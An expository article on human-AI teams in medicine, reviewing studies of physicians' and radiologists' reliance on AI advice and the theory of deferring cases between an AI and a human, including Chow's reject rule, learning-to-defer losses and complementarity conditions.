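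In the first study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions alone. They then saw the answers of an AI system based on the open-weight model Llama-4 Scout, along with the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and 37 of the 46 improved. The paper's counts imply that the AI alone was right on 644 of the 736 answers, or 87.5%.

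These physicians were fairly discerning. When they had been right and the AI wrong, they kept their answer in 31 of 48 decisions (65%). When they had been wrong and the AI right, they did not adopt its answer in 61 of 171 (36%). They were 1.8 times as likely to overrule the AI when they were right as when they were wrong, but they needed to be 3.6 times as likely for their overrules to break even. They made 30 more wrong overrules than right ones. Those 30, plus six decisions in which they dropped a right answer that the AI shared, account for the whole gap of 36 right answers between them and the AI.

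By a common standard, people use AI well if they adopt right advice more than half the time and resist wrong advice more than half the time. The dermatology physicians did both, at 64% and 65%, which Chanda and colleagues classify as appropriate reliance. The team was still less accurate than the AI, because the physicians had far more occasions to reject right advice than wrong advice. In the ulcerative colitis study, clinicians failed this standard, rejecting right advice about twice as often as they took it, but were still more accurate than both the AI and themselves unaided.

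Everyone in the study answered alone first, so part of the improvement may come from thinking about the question twice. The questions also came from public exam collections that may have been in the model's training data, and this could have widened its lead.

The second study tested plans for managing a patient's care, for which there is no single right answer. It appears in the 2026 version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025). The cases came from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists, and specialists rated every plausible action for each case by its benefit or harm. A plan scored well if it included the beneficial actions and left out the harmful ones, with more weight on the actions that mattered most. In a randomized trial, 101 physicians wrote plans for six cases each: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 through a chat window,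 and two with any resource they liked.

Access to AI improved the plans, but physicians who used it still scored below the leading models alone. They sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case and often left out the AI's good recommendations. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the physicians had added all of the AI's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and the AI's advice. So the physicians had something to add, and they scored below the models mainly because they used too little of the AI's advice.

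Physicians sometimes left out steps for reasons other than overruling the AI. Some in the AI group didn't use it at all. Others may have considered routine steps such as counseling or follow-up too obvious to write down, and the automatic grader often counted a step as missing if the plan only implied it. The gap between physicians and models therefore partly reflects how thoroughly they wrote out their plans.

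### Why explanations don't solve the problem

People might overrule more wisely if they could see the reasons for the AI's answer. Bansal and colleagues tested this with over 1,600 online participants, who either judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the law school admission test. The AIs were about as accurate as the participants, so that copying the AI wouldn't be the best strategy. On the reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time, and participants earned five cents for each right answer, plus a bonus if they got more than 90% right.

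Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words that had influenced the answer or, in the logic questions, a short argument for the answer. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. Teams reached 89% with confidence alone and 88% with highlighted words for the AI's answer. On average, all the teams were more accurate than either the person or the AI alone, but adding explanations never improved accuracy significantly over showing confidence alone.

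The averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so people became more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews anyway.

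If an explanation only makes people more likely to accept the AI's answers, they overrule the AI less often both when it is wrong and when it is right. When the AI is more accurate than the person, most decisions to overrule it are usually mistakes, so accepting more of its answers brings the team's accuracy closer to the AI's but can't raise it any higher. This could be why earlier studies with stronger AIs found that explanations improved decisions even though the teams were still less accurate than the AI alone.

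Bansal and colleagues also tried an explanation that changed with the AI's confidence. When confidence was low, the display highlighted evidence for both possible answers. People agreed with the AI less often on those reviews, as intended, but their accuracy didn't significantly improve. Low confidence was a useful warning, since seven of the AI's eight errors on each set of 50 reviews were in the less confident half. But the AI was still right on 18 of the 25 reviews in that half, so doubting it only helped people who could judge those reviews better than it could.

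Citations had a similar effect on the physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues. When physicians thought at least one cited passage supported the AI's answer, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% when they saw no support. But they resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, compared with 92% when they saw no support. The figures for wrong advice come from just 23 and 25 decisions. Nobody assigned good or bad citations at random, so the physicians may have judged passages more favorably when they already found the answer convincing.

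The AI's answers tended to be weaker when the physician saw no supporting citation, but that wasn't a good enough reason to overrule them. Among those decisions, when either the physician or the AI had been right, physicians overruled the AI 56 times and were right in 23. That is less than half, though better than their record when they did see support (8 out of 36).

### How radiologists weigh an AI's prediction

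People may also wrongly overrule the AI because they give its answer too little weight. The most detailed evidence comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists examined chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients, estimated the probability of each of several abnormalities, and said whether each one called for treatment or follow-up.

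The AI was CheXpert, an academic system trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It used only the image to give a probability for each abnormality. The experiment randomly varied whether radiologists saw these probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, including the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. Radiologists normally have this history, which the AI lacks.

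Most chest abnormalities have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five experienced chest specialists. The panel had also seen the clinical history, which made the comparison harder for the AI. Even so, the AI's AUROC of 0.85 was higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. Statistically combining the radiologists' own estimates with the AI's gave an AUROC of 0.88, so the radiologists' judgments contained information that the AI's didn't.

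Radiologists who saw the AI's predictions moved their estimates toward them, reducing the average distance between the two by 18%. Yet their average accuracy did not improve, whereas seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent but less accurate when its predicted probability was in the middle of the range, and these effects canceled out.

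To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own reading. Their model uses log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*) for a probability *p*, because independent pieces of evidence then simply add up:

log-odds of the final estimate = *b* × evidence from the AI + *d* × log-odds of the radiologist's own estimate

The AI's evidence is the logarithm of how many times more probable its output is if the abnormality is present than if it is absent. Someone who weighed everything correctly would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence (*b*) and their own (*d*). In the best-fitting version of the model, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so radiologists used most of their own information but only about a quarter of the AI's.

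Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of an abnormality at 30%, and the AI's output is nine times as likely if there is an abnormality as if there isn't. If the radiologist's evidence and the AI's are independent, the correct estimate is 79%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist arrives at 46%. A radiologist who acts only on estimates above 50% would overrule the AI, even though the combined evidence favors an abnormality.

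General distrust of the AI doesn't seem to be the reason. Before they started, the radiologists had seen 50 examples of its output and a summary of its record, and only 16% said afterward that they thought it inaccurate. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference. Reluctance to take back an answer isn't the whole reason either, because in about two thirds of the paired readings behind the estimates, radiologists read the same patient with and without the AI in sessions at least two weeks apart.

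Giving the AI too little weight explains why the radiologists gained less than they could have, but not why the AI's help sometimes made them worse, since even a small adjustment in the right direction is an improvement. In the model, the harm comes from a second mistake, treating the AI's prediction as separate evidence even though it and the radiologists' own reading came partly from the same X-ray.

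### Giving each case to the AI or the radiologist

If radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, showing them the AI's prediction would never have made their decisions worse on average. But they didn't, so Agarwal and colleagues asked whether each case would be best handled by the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. They let the choice depend only on the AI's prediction, and weighed the cost of wrong decisions against about $10 of a radiologist's time per patient.

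Letting radiologists decide after seeing the AI's prediction was rarely the best arrangement. When the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, seeing its prediction made radiologists more accurate, but the AI alone was more accurate still. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists alone were more accurate than the AI, and seeing its prediction made them less accurate. Radiologists also took 4% longer when they had the prediction.

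For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI alone should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If the cost is high enough, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Compared with having radiologists read everything unaided, the most accurate division of cases would reduce the harm from wrong decisions and save $4.90 of radiologist time per patient.

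The estimated value of human involvement depends on how people combine evidence. If they weighed it all correctly, the calculation would assign many more cases to a human assisted by the AI. Training might bring radiologists closer to weighing evidence correctly, but those in the experiment were more useful working separately from the AI, even though it was more accurate than most of them.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated this division from the experimental data and did not test it on new cases. The calculation covers one abnormality at a time and an AI that reads only the image. Radiologists might also read differently if they knew they were getting only the cases on which the AI was unsure.

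## When a case should go to a less accurate human

Agarwal and colleagues calculated a division of X-rays that gave some cases to radiologists working alone, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The theory behind such divisions began with a simpler problem, in which a machine either answers or gives no answer.

### Chow's rule

In the 1950s, engineers were building machines to read numbers printed in magnetic ink on documents such as checks. The machines sometimes misread worn or badly printed characters, so the engineers needed a way to have them reject doubtful characters and leave those for a person to inspect. C. K. Chow, an engineer at Burroughs and later at IBM, worked out when a machine should reject a character. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, sets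 out the rule and its consequences.

Suppose a right answer has no penalty, a wrong answer has a penalty of 1, and a rejection has a penalty of *c*. If the machine's best answer has probability *p* of being right, the average penalty for answering is 1 − *p*, so the machine should answer when *p* is greater than 1 − *c* and reject otherwise. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses *c* = 0.2 as an example for yes-or-no questions. The machine then answers yes if the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers no if it is below 0.2, and rejects anything in between. Only the comparison with the threshold matters, so probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

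Rejecting a case can also discard a correct answer. With a threshold of 0.8, the machine would have been right on about four out of five cases just below it, so rejecting five such cases prevents only about one error. Chow proved that the number of errors prevented per extra rejection always equals *c*, so preventing one more error takes more and more rejections as the threshold rises.

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every rejection, however hard the case is for the person who takes it over. That is reasonable if a clerk can read almost any rejected digit at a glance, but less so if the case is a blurred X-ray that a radiologist may also misread.

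### When the human can be wrong too

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of rejection, *c*(*x*), depends on the case *x*. If the only cost of handing over a case is that the human may get it wrong, then *c*(*x*) is the probability that they do, and the threshold, 1 − *c*(*x*), is the probability that they get it right.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the same rule from the errors of the whole team. The AI's answer to case *x* is *h*(*x*), the human's answer is *m* and the correct answer is *y*. The deferral rule *r*(*x*) is 1 if the human answers and 0 if the AI does. The system loss is the share of cases the team gets wrong:

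*L* = P(*h*(*x*) ≠ *y* and *r*(*x*) = 0) + P(*m* ≠ *y* and *r*(*x*) = 1)

The best rule follows in four steps:

1. The choice made for one value of *x* doesn't affect the loss at any other, so we can minimize the loss separately for each *x*.
2. If the AI answers, it should give the most probable answer. Its chance of being right is then the largest of the probabilities P(*y* | *x*), which we can call *A*(*x*).
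3. If the human answers, the chance of being right is *H*(*x*) = P(*m* = *y* | *x*).
4. The team should therefore defer when *H*(*x*) is at least *A*(*x*). When the two are equal, either choice is equally good.

If the human's chance of error is a constant *c*, this is Chow's rule again.

A case should go to whichever member of the team is more likely to be right about it, regardless of who is more accurate overall. Low confidence from the AI is not enough to justify deferral. If the AI has a 55% chance of being right and the human has a 50% chance, the AI should answer. If the AI has a 90% chance but the human has a 97% chance, the human should answer.

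Both probabilities are conditional on *x*, the AI's input. The human may have other information, but the deferral rule can't use it. *H*(*x*) is therefore the human's average accuracy over all cases with the same *x*. Estimating *H*(*x*) requires records of human decisions, which the next section covers.

### What deferral adds to the AI's accuracy

When the AI keeps a case, the team's answer is the AI's answer. Any difference in accuracy between the team and the AI must therefore come from the deferred cases:

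team's accuracy − AI's accuracy = share deferred × (human's accuracy on deferred cases − AI's accuracy on deferred cases)

This is another way of counting the opportunity cases that go to the human and subtracting the risk cases that do.

Deferring 10% of cases to the human raises the team's accuracy by two percentage points only if the human is 20 points more accurate than the AI on those cases. The human's accuracy on the other 90% doesn't affect the result.

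*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) treats this gain as the causal effect of deferral. If a system stores both the AI's and the human's answers to deferred cases, evaluators can compare them directly. If it stores only the human's answers, evaluators can use a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above the deferral threshold with cases just below it. This measures the effect only near the threshold, so a hospital that wants to know whether deferral is still helping should keep recording the AI's answers to deferred cases.

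### An example with easy and hard cases

Suppose 80% of cases are easy and 20% are hard, and the AI's input is enough to tell the easy cases from the hard ones. The table compares an AI with two improved versions, one better on the hard cases and the other on the easy ones.

| | Human | Original AI | AI improved on hard cases | AI improved on easy cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on easy cases (80%) | 80% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
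| Accuracy on hard cases (20%) | 72% | 60% | 75% | 60% |
| Accuracy on all cases | 78.4% | 88% | 91% | 91.2% |
| Team that defers the hard cases | – | 90.4% | 90.4% | 93.6% |

The human is 9.6 points less accurate than the original AI overall, but 12 points more accurate on the hard cases, which make up 20% of the total. Deferring those cases to the human adds 20% × 12 = 2.4 points, raising accuracy from 88% for the AI alone to 90.4% for the team.

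Suppose the AI's confidence matches its accuracy in each group, and the team defers to the human whenever confidence is below 80%. When the AI's accuracy on the hard cases reaches 75%, its confidence is still below 80%, so the rule still sends those cases to the human, even though the human is now less accurate on them, at 72%. The team's accuracy stays at 90.4%, while the AI alone reaches 91%. The optimal rule would compare the AI's accuracy with the human's on the hard cases and let the AI answer everything.

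The right threshold for the hard cases is 72%, which is lower than the human's overall accuracy of 78.4% because the human also does worse on hard cases than on average. Deferring whenever the AI is less than 78.4% sure would cause the same loss.

The AI's overall accuracy isn't enough to decide whether to defer hard cases to the human, as the last column shows. The two improved AIs are almost equally accurate, at 91% and 91.2%, but deferring those cases lowers accuracy by 0.6 points with one and raises it by 2.4 with the other. However much an AI improves on easy cases, that improvement doesn't reduce what the human adds on hard ones.

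### Three meanings of "the AI is better"

An AI can be better than a human on average, on every recognizable group of cases, or on every single case.

If the AI is better only on average, deferring to the human may still help, as it did with the original AI in the example. For this to work, the human must do better than the AI on some group of cases that the deferral rule can identify.

If the AI is at least as accurate as the human on every recognizable group of cases, deferring cases to the human can't improve on the AI alone. A recognizable group is one that the deferral rule can identify from the information it has, such as the hard cases in the example. The total gain in accuracy is the sum of the gains from each deferred group, and none of those can be positive.

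The human may still be right on many of the cases the AI gets wrong. Suppose the errors of the AI that scores 75% on hard cases are independent of the human's within both the easy and hard groups. The human is then right and the AI wrong on 4% of the easy cases and 18% of the hard ones, or 6.8% of all cases. Someone who always chose the right answer whenever either had it would score 97.8%, but no deferral rule that can only tell easy cases from hard ones would beat the AI's 91%.

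If the AI is right on every case the human gets right, even a perfect rule for choosing between them can't be more accurate than the AI alone. Deferring to the human can also be worthless under much weaker conditions, when the human is right on some cases the AI gets wrong.

The groups a team can recognize depend on the information it has. Suppose half of the hard X-rays come from a portable scanner, where the AI scores 70% and the human 84%. On the other half, the AI scores 80% and the human 60%. The averages are still 75% and 72%, so deferring all the hard cases to the human would lower the team's accuracy. But a rule based on which scanner took each image could defer only the portable ones. That would add 10% × 14 = 1.4 points and bring the team to 92.4%. An AI that is more accurate in every group checked may therefore still be less accurate than the human in a group that nobody has checked.

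### How much accuracy has to vary

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, study how a team's results depend on differences between groups. Their model also covers people who have the final say, because the human can have any weight from 0 to 1 in each group. A weight of 0.25 could mean, for example, that the team uses the human's answer a quarter of the time. If group *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of cases, the AI's error rate there is *a*ᵢ, the human's is *h*ᵢ and the human's weight is *w*ᵢ, then

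reduction in errors compared with the AI alone = sum over groups of *p*ᵢ × *w*ᵢ × (*a*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ)

Under deferral, every weight is 0 or 1, and this becomes the earlier formula for the gain.

Donahue and colleagues prove that complementarity is impossible when neither member's error rate varies between groups, when one member is at least as good as the other in every group, or when the human has the same weight in every group. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) describes complementarity as achievable exactly when each member has an advantage on some subset of cases. The paper adds that the members' confidence alone can't generally reveal those subsets, a problem which a later section discusses.

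The model also shows how large the differences between groups must be. For a team that defers only the hard cases, the condition for beating a stronger AI is

(AI's error rate on hard cases − its average) − (human's error rate on hard cases − their average) > human's average error rate − AI's average error rate

The left side measures how much more the AI's performance drops on hard cases than the human's does. With the original AI, it is (40 − 12) − (28 − 21.6) = 21.6 points, above the 9.6-point gap between their averages. When the AI improves on the hard cases, the left side falls to (25 − 9) − 6.4 = 9.6 points and the gap grows to 12.6. This kind of improvement weakens the case for deferral in two ways, by making the AI's accuracy more even across cases and by increasing its overall lead.

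Deferral can help even when the human and the AI both do worse on the same cases. In this example, both were less accurate on the hard cases, but deferral helped because the AI's accuracy fell further. Donahue and colleagues prove that this can happen with their own example, in which both members have higher losses in the same group but the team outperforms each of them.

A team that can only roughly tell which cases the human handles better needs larger differences in accuracy to benefit. Suppose it follows the human on 75% of the hard cases and 25% of the easy ones, choosing at random within each group. With the original AI, it gains 20% × 0.75 × 12 = 1.8 points on the hard cases but loses 80% × 0.25 × 15 = 3 points on the easy ones. It ends up at 86.8%, below the AI's 88%, even though it follows the human more often where the human is better. Easy cases are four times as common as hard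 ones, so giving the human 15% of them would cancel the gain on the hard cases.

The same rough choices can help when errors vary more from case to case. In an example from Donahue and colleagues, doctors grade the severity of a disease with an average error of 0.75 grades, compared with 0.5 for an algorithm. Two kinds of patient are equally common, and the doctors' weight is 0.25 for one kind and 0.75 for the other. The table shows two ways of spreading the same average errors across the patients.

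| | Doctors' error, by kind of patient | Algorithm's error, by kind of patient | Team's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less variation | 1.00 and 0.50 | 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.53 |
| More variation | 1.15 and 0.35 | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.45 |

Only the team in the second row beats the algorithm, although neither member's average error nor the doctors' weights have changed.

Differences in accuracy that make a team more useful may also be unfair. For example, the hard cases could be patients from an ethnic group that is rare in the AI's training data. Donahue and colleagues prove that a team with complementarity can't improve on the human alone in every group. If it did, the AI would have to be better than the human in every group, and complementarity would be impossible. In the two-group example, the original AI is 35 percentage points less accurate on hard cases than on easy ones. Deferral narrows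 that difference to 23 points, but accuracy on hard cases is still only the human's 72%.

### What the human knows and the AI doesn't

One reason a less accurate human may be better on some cases is that they have information the AI lacks. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors can assess its risk with a score based on nine variables, but they may also consider whether the patient takes anticoagulants, which the score leaves out.

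Deferral can waste much of this knowledge, because the rule assigns each case before the human's side information is available. Take 100 cases that look the same to an AI that is 70% accurate on them. In 20, the human knows a decisive fact and is always right. In the other 80, the human is right 60% of the time. The human's average is 68%, so the optimal rule sends none of the 100 cases to the human. If the AI was 70% accurate on both kinds of case, and the human could flag and decide those 20, the team would get 76 right.

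Even perfect deferral can't combine the AI's partial evidence with the human's. Pugnana and colleagues illustrate this with a task that has four possible answers, one for each combination of two yes-or-no facts. The AI knows one fact and the human knows the other, so each has to guess between two answers and is right half the time. No deferral rule based on the AI's fact can do better than 50%. If all four answers are equally likely, an ideal chooser that always picked whichever of the two was right would reach 75%, while someone who knew both facts would always be right.

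The impossibility results of Donahue and colleagues don't cover this kind of pooling, because they rest on the assumption that the team's error rate in each group lies between the human's and the AI's. Here the team could do better than both. If the AI is more accurate in every group, deferring to the human has no benefit, but the human may still have information worth adding to the AI's input.

Pugnana and colleagues propose a system that can ask the human for information such as a test result, a medical history or a level of certainty instead of a final answer. A second model receives this information along with the original input. Ordinary deferral is the special case in which the human supplies an answer and the second model repeats it. The system requires the human to put useful knowledge into a form the second model can use.

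### The cost of asking

So far, we have counted only the human's errors against deferral, but people's time also costs money. Mozannar and Sontag include a cost of asking the human that varies by case. The team should then defer a case only if the human's accuracy on it exceeds the AI's by at least the cost of asking divided by the cost of an error.

On the hard cases in the earlier example, the human makes 12 fewer errors per 100 cases than the original AI. If each reading costs $10, the figure Agarwal and colleagues used for a radiologist's time, preventing one error costs about $83. If the AI improves from 60% to 70% on those cases, the human prevents only two errors per 100, at $500 each. Deferral can therefore stop being worthwhile even though the human is still more accurate on those cases.

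When people have time for only a fixed number of cases, Pugnana and colleagues prove that it is best to give them the cases on which their help reduces the expected loss most, and to stop early if the remaining cases would not benefit. These may not be the cases on which the AI is least sure. Suppose people have time for only one of two equally large groups. In the first, the AI is 55% accurate and the human 58%. In the second, the AI is 70% accurate and the human 85%. Giving people the first group, where the AI is less sure, would prevent three errors per 100 cases, while giving them the second would prevent 15.

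### When errors have different costs

A missed tumor usually does more harm than an unnecessary follow-up scan. When some errors are more harmful than others, the human's knowledge is valuable only if it can change what the team does. In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove that the value of consulting the human equals the expected loss from keeping the AI's chosen action after learning what the human knows. That value is zero if nothing the human could report would change the best action, no matter how much the report would improve the prediction.

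Suppose an AI puts the probability of a disease at 30%, and a doctor's opinion is equally likely to lower it to 20% or raise it to 40%. If a missed disease and an unnecessary treatment are equally bad, the team should treat only if the probability is above 50%, so the doctor's opinion changes nothing. If a missed disease is twice as bad as an unnecessary treatment, the team should treat above 33%. The doctor's opinion then changes the decision half the time, when it raises the probability to 40%.

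Shah and colleagues tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays, using an AI classifier and five radiologists who each assessed five conditions. For each of the 25 pairs of radiologist and condition, the researchers estimated how much the radiologist's reading improved the AI's prediction and how much it improved the resulting decision. They used the majority opinion of the other four radiologists as the correct answer.

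When false alarms and misses were treated as equally bad, readings that improved the prediction more also tended to improve the decision more, with an average correlation of 0.48. When a false alarm was treated as five times as bad as a miss, treatment made sense only above a probability of 83%, and the AI's estimates were rarely close to that. In 18 of the 25 pairs, no reading had any estimated value for the decision. Even among the tenth of cases on which the radiologist and AI disagreed most, the reading had no estimated value in an average of 97%, compared with 11% when the errors were treated as equally bad.

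The 25 pairs share the same five radiologists and 500 images, so they are much weaker evidence than 25 separate experiments. But the comparison keeps the radiologists, images and AI fixed and changes only the costs. A hospital that sends radiologists the cases where they disagree most with the AI could therefore spend much of their time on readings that would not change any patient's treatment.

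## Learning a deferral rule from records of human decisions

The optimal rule defers a case when the human is more likely than the AI to be right about it. Nobody knows those two probabilities in advance, so a learning algorithm has to estimate them from past cases.

In *learning to defer*, an algorithm uses records of past cases to produce a classifier, which answers cases, and a deferral rule, which selects the cases to leave to a human. For each past case, it needs the AI's input, the correct answer and the answer a human gave. For chest X-rays, *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang et al., 2023) suggests using one radiologist's reading as the human answer and the consensus of at least three others as the correct one. The records don't show what else the radiologist knew about the patient.

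### Deferral as an extra class

The goal is to minimize the system loss, the share of cases the team gets wrong. Learning algorithms usually improve a model through many tiny adjustments, but a tiny adjustment rarely changes any of the team's answers, so the error count doesn't show which way to adjust. Algorithms therefore minimize a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss.

Mozannar and Sontag built their surrogate loss by treating deferral as one more possible answer. For a task with ten labels, the model has eleven outputs, which are positive numbers that add up to 1. If the largest output belongs to a label, the AI gives that label as its answer. If it belongs to deferral, the human answers. The loss on one training case is

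loss = −log(output for the correct label) − [human right] × log(output for deferral)

where [human right] is 1 if the human's recorded answer was correct and 0 if it wasn't. The first term is the standard loss for training a classifier, and it falls as the output for the correct label rises. The second term falls as the deferral output rises, but it counts only when the human was right. Because the outputs add up to 1, deferral has to compete with the labels.

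Suppose 100 training cases look identical to the AI. Label A is correct in 70 of them and label B in 30, and the human was right in 75. If the outputs for A, B and deferral are *a*, *b* and *d*, the total loss is

−70 log *a* − 30 log *b* − 75 log *d*

This is smallest when the outputs are in the proportions 70 to 30 to 75, which gives 0.40, 0.17 and 0.43 after dividing by their sum, 175. Deferral has the largest output, so the human gets the case. This is the right choice because the human is right 75% of the time, while answering A would be right only 70% of the time. If A were correct in 80 of the 100 cases, the outputs would be 0.46, 0.11 and 0.43, and the AI would answer.

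In general, the output for each label settles at the label's probability divided by 1 + *H*(*x*), where *H*(*x*) is the human's chance of being right. The output for deferral settles at *H*(*x*) divided by 1 + *H*(*x*). Comparing the outputs is therefore the same as comparing the AI's and the human's chances of being right. Mozannar and Sontag call a loss with this property consistent. With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any function, minimizing a consistent loss gives the optimal rule.

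The loss depends on whether the human was right, but not on which wrong answer the human gave. This helps when human answers are available for only some cases, because a second model can predict whether the human would have been right on the rest. Mozannar and Sontag tried this on small photographs of animals and vehicles, with human answers for 5,000 photos and none for another 50,000. The team was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.2% for the human alone.

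### Training the two parts together

A simpler method is to train two models separately. The first is a classifier trained to be as accurate as possible, and the second predicts whether the human will be right. The system defers when the human's predicted chance of being right is higher than the classifier's. This method is also consistent, but it can fail when the models are too simple for the task.

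Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of cases and a classifier that must separate two labels with a straight line. The human is always right on the larger group, where no straight line can separate the labels and, for some cases, the AI's input isn't enough to tell them apart at all. A straight line works well for the smaller group. But a classifier trained on its own is fitted to both groups, and ends up with a line that suits neither. It is better to fit the line to the smaller group and defer the larger group to the human.

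The table adds some illustrative numbers, with 60% of cases in the larger group.

| | Line fitted to all cases | Line fitted to the smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy on the larger group (60%) | 70% | 50% |
| AI's accuracy on the smaller group (40%) | 70% | 95% |
| AI alone | 70% | 68% |
| Team that defers the larger group | 88% | 98% |

The second AI is slightly less accurate alone, but its team is 10 points more accurate.

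When Mozannar and Sontag simulated 200 random versions of this kind of problem, joint training beat separate training by an average of 6.4 points (95% interval 3.7 to 9.1). To get this result, they had to change the loss so that the classifier ignored the correct labels of cases the human got right. The original loss trained the classifier to fit every case, so joint training only matched separate training.

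Ignoring the labels of cases the human got right can be harmful when the AI is more accurate than the human. Suppose 100 cases look identical, the AI's best label is correct in 90 of them, and the human is right 60% of the time whichever label is correct. If the loss ignores the labels of the 60 cases the human got right, the best label counts in only 36 of the other 40. Deferral still counts in 60, so the rule gives these cases to the human and accuracy on them falls from 90% to 60%. If the loss gives the ignored labels half their usual weight, the best label's total is 63 (36 plus half of 54) and the AI keeps the cases. The right weight varies by task, so researchers usually choose it by testing several on separate data.

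Joint training has also worked outside simulations. *Learning to Complement Humans* (Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, 2020) applied it to a scientific discovery task and a medical diagnosis task. In both, the team outperformed the people alone and the machine alone.

### What consistency doesn't guarantee

A consistent loss gives the optimal rule only if the model can represent any function, which no real model can. Mozannar and colleagues therefore looked at a second guarantee, called realizable consistency. If some permitted classifier and deferral rule would together make the team right on every case, minimizing a loss with this guarantee finds such a pair. The 2020 loss doesn't have this property.

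The reason is that it penalizes the classifier for getting a label wrong even when the team defers the case to a human who gets it right. Suppose the human is right on a case, and the outputs are 0.05 for the correct label, 0.05 for the other label and 0.90 for deferral. The team gets this case right, but the 2020 loss is 3.10. The lowest it can go is 1.39, when the output is split equally between the correct label and deferral. Mozannar and colleagues proposed this loss instead:

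loss = −2 × log(output for the correct label + [human right] × output for deferral)

In the same example, this loss is only 0.10. When the human is right, the model can reduce the loss equally by learning the correct label or by deferring.

The table shows the accuracy of teams that Mozannar and colleagues trained with four methods. The first row uses simulated data for which a perfect classifier and rule exist, and the other rows use answers from real people. The rule in the last column uses only the AI's confidence, without estimating the human's accuracy.

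| Task | Joint, 2023 loss | Joint, 2020 loss | Separate | AI's confidence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data | 97.9% | 89.1% | 91.8% | 88.2% |
| Small photographs | 96.9% | 96.0% | 96.8% | 96.6% |
| Heavily distorted photographs | 75.5% | 70.7% | 74.3% | 75.6% |
| Hate speech | 92.4% | 91.3% | 92.1% | 92.6% |
| Predicting reoffending | 67.0% | 66.8% | 67.7% | 67.8% |
| X-rays, collapsed lung | 97.6% | 96.3% | 97.8% | 97.2% |
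| X-rays, airspace opacity | 91.3% | 90.8% | 90.5% | 89.9% |

The new loss has a clear advantage on the simulated data. On the real data, separate training is always within 1.3 points of the best method in the table, and Mozannar and colleagues recommend trying it first. Even the rule that ignores the human's accuracy does well, perhaps because that accuracy varied too little between cases or was too hard to predict, so estimating it didn't help much.

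Mozannar and colleagues could not determine whether their new loss was also consistent in the original sense. In *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), Mao, Mohri and Zhong proved that it is, so one loss can have both guarantees. A hospital cannot work out from either guarantee how many records it needs, and real teams rarely have a classifier and rule that would make them right on every case.

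### Why the search can be hard

Even with a good loss, finding the best classifier and rule can take too much computation. Without deferral, if a straight line separates two labels perfectly, an algorithm can find such a line quickly. Mozannar and colleagues proved that deferral removes this guarantee. Suppose a perfect pair exists in which the classifier and the rule each use a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions. No efficient algorithm can always find a pair that does better than coin flips by any fixed margin, unless NP and RP, two classes of computational problems, are the same, and most computer scientists believe they are different.

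The proof uses a human who always answers no. The team then answers yes only when the rule assigns the case to the classifier and the classifier outputs yes, so the "yes" cases are those on the correct side of two lines. Finding two such lines was already known to be hard.

This result concerns the worst case, and real data may be much easier. Mozannar and colleagues also give an exact method that works on moderately sized datasets. They tested it on 1,000 simulated cases for which the best possible team would have an error rate of 7.5%. The exact method's error rate on new cases was 11.2%, compared with 17.8% for the 2023 loss and 21.4% for the 2020 loss.

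It is just as difficult to design a shortlist of labels from which the human must choose. De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*. In one of their examples, three labels have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. The human can always tell the second from the third but confuses both with the first. The best shortlist leaves out the most probable label, because the human is then right 60% of the time, compared with 49% when choosing among all three. They proved that finding the best shortlist is computationally hard in general, and so is finding one guaranteed to come reasonably close. But a simple method that adds one label at a time found nearly optimal shortlists in their simulations.

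### Adding a rule to a finished model

Joint training helps most when the classifier must give up accuracy on some cases to do well on others. It matters less for a very capable model. The optimal classifier gives the most probable label for every case, whether or not a human is available, so a model that can already do this gains nothing from specializing.
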